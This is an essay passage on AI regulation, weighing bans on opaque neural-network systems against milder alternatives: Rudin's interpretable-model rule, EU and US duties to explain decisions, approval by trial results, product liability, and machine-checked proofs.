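Societies have given up useful technologies before, though critics who consider restraint hopeless often assume they never have. Governments have undertaken or seriously considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt at a treaty against them had failed. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later there is still no confirmed human clone.

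Restraint in developing weapons may be more common than it looks, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces. But a government that says it gave up a weapon on principle may have found it useless. For example, American planes seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to wash out enemy supply routes with rain. A treaty banned hostile weather modification in 1977, but the method had been unreliable.

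Military competition ended one famous restriction on a technology. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argues that Japan largely abandoned firearms for more than two centuries after 1600. Other historians think he exaggerated, since the government controlled guns but never gave them up completely. Japan was at peace during this period and had little contact with foreign armies, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

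A ban is hard to enforce when nobody can check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nuclear programmes are easier to detect because they need rare materials and large plants. Violations of Amish limits on technology are also easy to detect, since neighbours soon notice a tractor in a field.

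Restrictions that have lasted usually have several things in common. People gain little by breaking them, or can get most of the benefit another way, as infertile couples can without cloning. A few institutions control the technology, so a few decisions are enough to stop it. Others can see violations, and most people find the technology repugnant or at least do not miss it. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion, as well as fear of retaliation, has kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

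A general ban on opaque systems would have almost none of these advantages. Neural networks are profitable at every stage of their development, more than a billion people use them, and anyone with a copy of a small one can run it at home. Aguirre's cap on computation avoids part of this problem because few firms make the chips, but the United States and China would still have to give up something both consider valuable.

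A restriction on courts and benefits offices would be much more like the German ruling. The state runs these institutions and can order them to stop using opaque systems, readable models are often about as accurate for their decisions, and no foreign rival gains if they comply. Violations would be easy to detect when an agency bought a system, because it would have to sign a contract, but hard when a caseworker used one on her own phone.

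## Weaker rules aimed at the same harms

Even a restriction that would last is hard to justify if a milder rule would prevent the same harms. Legislators could require sellers to look for a readable model first, make institutions explain their decisions, approve systems based on their results, make companies pay when an unreadable product injures someone, or let opaque systems make proposals that something else checks. Each of these rules would address at least part of the concern about reasons or about safety. They would do less for a community that wants to understand and repair its own tools.

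### Rudin's conditional rule

In 2019, Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. In a later statement to the Senate, she applied the rule to tables of data with uncertain outcomes and said it should cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would make exceptions where a model is 100 percent accurate or people can easily check its result.

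The seller would have to show that no interpretable model is as good as the black box. Rudin suggests that if one turned out to exist, selling the black box could count as a form of false advertising.

The seller's task is impossible if taken literally. CORELS can prove that no other rule list scores better on a given set of records, but the proof covers only one type of model and one choice of inputs. A points score, or a rule list that used the ratio of debt to income, might do better. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin says the organisers did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Years later, new algorithms produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card, so a seller who searched honestly in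 2018 might not have found such a model.

A workable version would instead require the seller to make a reasonable search for a readable model. A regulator could list the methods the seller must try, then let outside researchers use the data to look for a better readable model. If they found one, the seller's permission would expire after a set period, such as a year.

The regulator would also have to define equal accuracy. Suppose a seller tests two models on 5,000 past cases. Both are right or both are wrong in 4,700 of them. In the other 300, the opaque model is right 160 times and the readable one 140 times, a difference of 0.4 percentage points overall. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, but the result is also compatible with a true gap of a full percentage point. The seller would have to use the readable model if required to prove that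 the opaque one is better, but could keep the opaque model if the regulator had to prove that the readable one is as good. The outcome in close cases therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, which Rudin's rule places on the seller.

An inspectable model may also leave people work that an opaque one would do. Rudin's group helped develop 2HELPS2B, a points score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. She says it is as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same data. But neurologists have to identify the relevant features in recordings of the patient's brain activity before anyone can add up the points. A hospital with no neurologist at night might prefer a slightly less accurate network that reads the recordings itself.

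Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods were. This would at least force sellers to try some interpretable methods, and a court could see how much accuracy it gained by buying an opaque product.

The conditional rule addresses all three arguments for the boundary when a readable model is as good as an opaque one. Defendants can get true reasons, reviewers can look for faults before anyone uses the model, and a county can hire someone else to maintain it. But the rule addresses none of these arguments when the opaque model is better, and a defendant still has a claim to reasons even if a network is two points more accurate.

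### A duty to explain decisions in Europe

A duty to explain lets an institution use any system as long as it can explain the system's decisions to the people they affect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

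A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

The EU court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Handing over a formula or listing every step of the calculation is not enough, and the agency must explain even a complex calculation. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation.

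The judgment deals well with secrecy but less clearly with opacity. The court said it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. The hypothetical bank could truthfully tell its applicant that it would have approved her if repayments had taken 25 percent of her income. If the bank used a network with a billion weights, it could produce a similar statement by running the network again with different figures. Such a statement is correct for the case it describes, unlike the misleading three-rule explanation.

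However, it covers only that case. If the applicant missed another payment, the network would reject her application even at 25 percent, and the bank might retrain it before she applied again. She also would not learn whether the bank had a good reason for refusing her. A larger network might have counted her postcode against her, and a letter about her income would not reveal that.

A strict national court could rule that a bank has not explained the principles "actually applied" if nobody knows what they are. The duty to explain would then work much like a ban on using unreadable networks for these decisions. A lenient court could accept the what-if statement and let the bank keep using the network.

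Newer EU rules on consumer credit, which apply from 20 November 2026, extend the duty to explain to assessments that merely involve automated processing. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three German scholars concluded that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. If they are right, the new rules will lead to more explanation letters, but the letters won't be much more useful.

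### Lenders' reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of someone's car counted against her, the lender must say so, even if the connection with repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

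The commentary describes a way to choose the reasons: name the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average for applicants who barely pass. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history, 15 for income and 10 for years in her job, while applicants who barely pass average 35, 25 and 12. Her shortfalls are 15, 10 and 2, so the lender names payment history and income. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so its owner has to estimate how much each one contributed, and different methods can give different reasons.

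In a 2022 circular on such cases, the CFPB said that a lender could not excuse breaking the law by saying its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on using standard lists of reasons (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center counted 67 withdrawn documents but pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, though the bureau no longer relies on the circulars to enforce that duty.

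A bigger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when Regulation B lost its "effects test", according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that hurt one group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. The duty to give reasons is not among the three changes Cooley lists. But a refusal letter describes only one applicant, so it cannot reveal that a lender turns down far more women than men. The effects test gave regulators an additional reason to look for such patterns. The campaign group Better Markets has criticised a federal bank regulator's new AI guidance for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

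From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A customer who sees that the bank has the wrong salary on file can have it corrected, but if all 200 entries are right, she still won't know which ones led to the refusal.

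### Explaining every automated decision

In *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable* (2024), programmer Martin Fowler argues that a duty to explain decisions should apply whatever technique the software uses. Avis once charged him a one-way fee of more than 150 percent of the rental price, even though he had returned the car to the airport where he collected it. The company rejected his appeal, and its agent could not explain why. Fowler suspects a software error, though probably not an AI one. A ban on neural networks would not have helped him, but a duty to explain might have exposed the mistake at once.

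He makes the same point about social media, where a law that replaces a platform's "algorithm" with a reverse-chronological feed only substitutes one algorithm for another. He would rather require the platform to explain why each post appears where it does. He would not demand a full justification for every hotel price, but he would demand one if a friend kept seeing different prices for the same goods.

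Under Fowler's rule, a person may use an AI system's suggestion but must be able to justify the decision without mentioning the computer. This avoids the objection that a boundary based on technique is arbitrary. It also covers Robodebt, whose notices did not explain the calculation. But the rule is less of an alternative to the boundary than his title suggests, because he accepts that most current AI tools cannot explain their decisions and considers this a reasonable ground for restricting them until they can.

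Duties to explain decisions address the argument about reasons only as far as the explanations are true. They do little for safety, because an explanation usually comes after the decision and goes to someone who asks for it. An asthmatic wrongly sent home from a hospital would need treatment more than an explanation. The farmers in the valley could also get a good explanation of every watering decision and still be unable to repair the controller.

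### Approval by measured results

Regulators can approve a medicine without knowing how it works, and could treat opaque systems the same way. The maker would name one use, decide in advance what to measure, and run a trial. After approval, the regulator would keep counting errors and could withdraw the system.

Rudin supports public testing alongside her own rule. NIST, the American standards institute, tests face recognition programs from any developer, and she proposes that it test other kinds of algorithms too. She also warns that agencies reuse models for new purposes, such as applying a bail model to parole decisions, so approval for one use should not cover another.

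Testing can catch serious faults that nobody has explained. During California's 2018 wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that BreezoMeter's learned model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Comparing the ratings with official readings on smoky days could have exposed the problem without anyone inspecting the model.

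Small improvements are harder to measure. Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a network reduces wrong decisions from 10 percent to 9 percent. The office needs about 13,500 claims decided with the network and 13,500 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An office that handles 3,000 claims a year would need nine years, and the supplier would have replaced the network long before then. Offices could run a trial together, and a regulator could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA already does for medical devices if the maker specifies what will change and how it will test the changes.

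Courts can run trials too. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied an experiment in which judges saw a risk score in some cases but not in others. The score made little difference to their decisions overall. But before approving such a score, a regulator would have to decide how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented crime, and defendants and prosecutors may well disagree about the number.

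Approving systems by their results answers much of the safety argument when people can count the errors and survive them. It works less well against rare disasters and harm to groups too small to show up in a trial. It also does not address the argument about reasons, since a defendant who learns that a system is right 90 percent of the time still does not know why it classified her as dangerous. Similarly, a trial would only confirm to the farmers that the network improves harvests.

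### Liability that makes opacity costly

Liability law can allow opaque products to be sold but require their manufacturers to pay when nobody can find out what went wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

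The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

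Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump, and a patient collapses after an overdose. If the pump had used a readable dosing rule, its maker could show which rule applied and argue that it was medically sound. The maker of the network can present trial results, but these show only that overdoses are rare. If ten patients a year have claims worth €200,000 each and only two can prove them, the maker pays €400,000. If the presumptions allow seven to succeed, it pays €1.4 million. The extra €1 million gives the maker a reason to invest in a safer design, or in one whose failures it can explain.

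The presumptions depend on national law, because EU directives bind governments, which have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws carrying this one out. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

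National laws may also differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker of an unreadable network might try this defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and the directive's replacement lets countries keep such exclusions under certain conditions.

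Liability addresses part of the safety argument, mainly by changing what companies find profitable. It can do little about harms that victims never notice, such as a missed chance of treatment. The directive also leaves out most of the decisions at issue in the argument about reasons. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not discrimination or the refusal of a loan or benefit. Rudin observes that a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that built the score is unaffected. The directive would not change that. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue both the users and the makers of AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

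### Checking what an opaque system proposes

A result can be much easier to check than to find. The 3-SAT problem asks whether *n* unknowns, each true or false, can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where a condition might be "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Checking one set of values is quick, but there are 2^*n* possible sets. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, in the worst case, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

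In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check each step. The program's small core, which people wrote and specialists can read, applies fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians therefore don't need to trust the AI or know how it found the proof, but they do need to read the theorem's formal statement, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a different theorem.

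This arrangement answers all three arguments, but only for what the check covers. The proof supplies the reasons, and a sound checker will catch any mistake in it. Mathematicians can keep using and simplifying the proof even if OpenAI withdraws the system that found it. Ordinary code from a language model can work similarly if people read it or prove that it meets a specification.

Some practical decisions have the same structure. The valley's network could propose a weekly watering timetable, and a short program could confirm that every farm gets its agreed hours and that the canal can carry the water. If the company left, the farmers could keep using the last timetable. A benefits office could use a network to read scanned payslips, then ask claimants to confirm the figures before it calculates payments with readable rules. Fowler suggests that people could also study how opaque models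 decide and then write explicit logic to replace them, much as Go players have learned from computers' moves.

Most decisions about individuals lack a test of this kind. A program can compare the many parts of a timetable with agreed conditions, but a bail decision is only a yes or a no. Anyone who could check that answer against the facts and the law could have made the decision without the network. Once a judge has detained someone, later events can't show what that person would have done if released. People also disagree about the right answer. No proof checker can apply legal terms such as "suitable for a child" or "fit for work" until someone has decided what they mean.

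An agency might instead have an official approve each of the computer's proposals, but Colorado's caseworkers approved thousands of wrong decisions under such an arrangement. Fowler thinks an official who agrees with the computer too often should arouse suspicion. Under his rule, the official would have to give reasons that justify the decision without the computer's recommendation, so she would still do most of the work the agency hoped to save.
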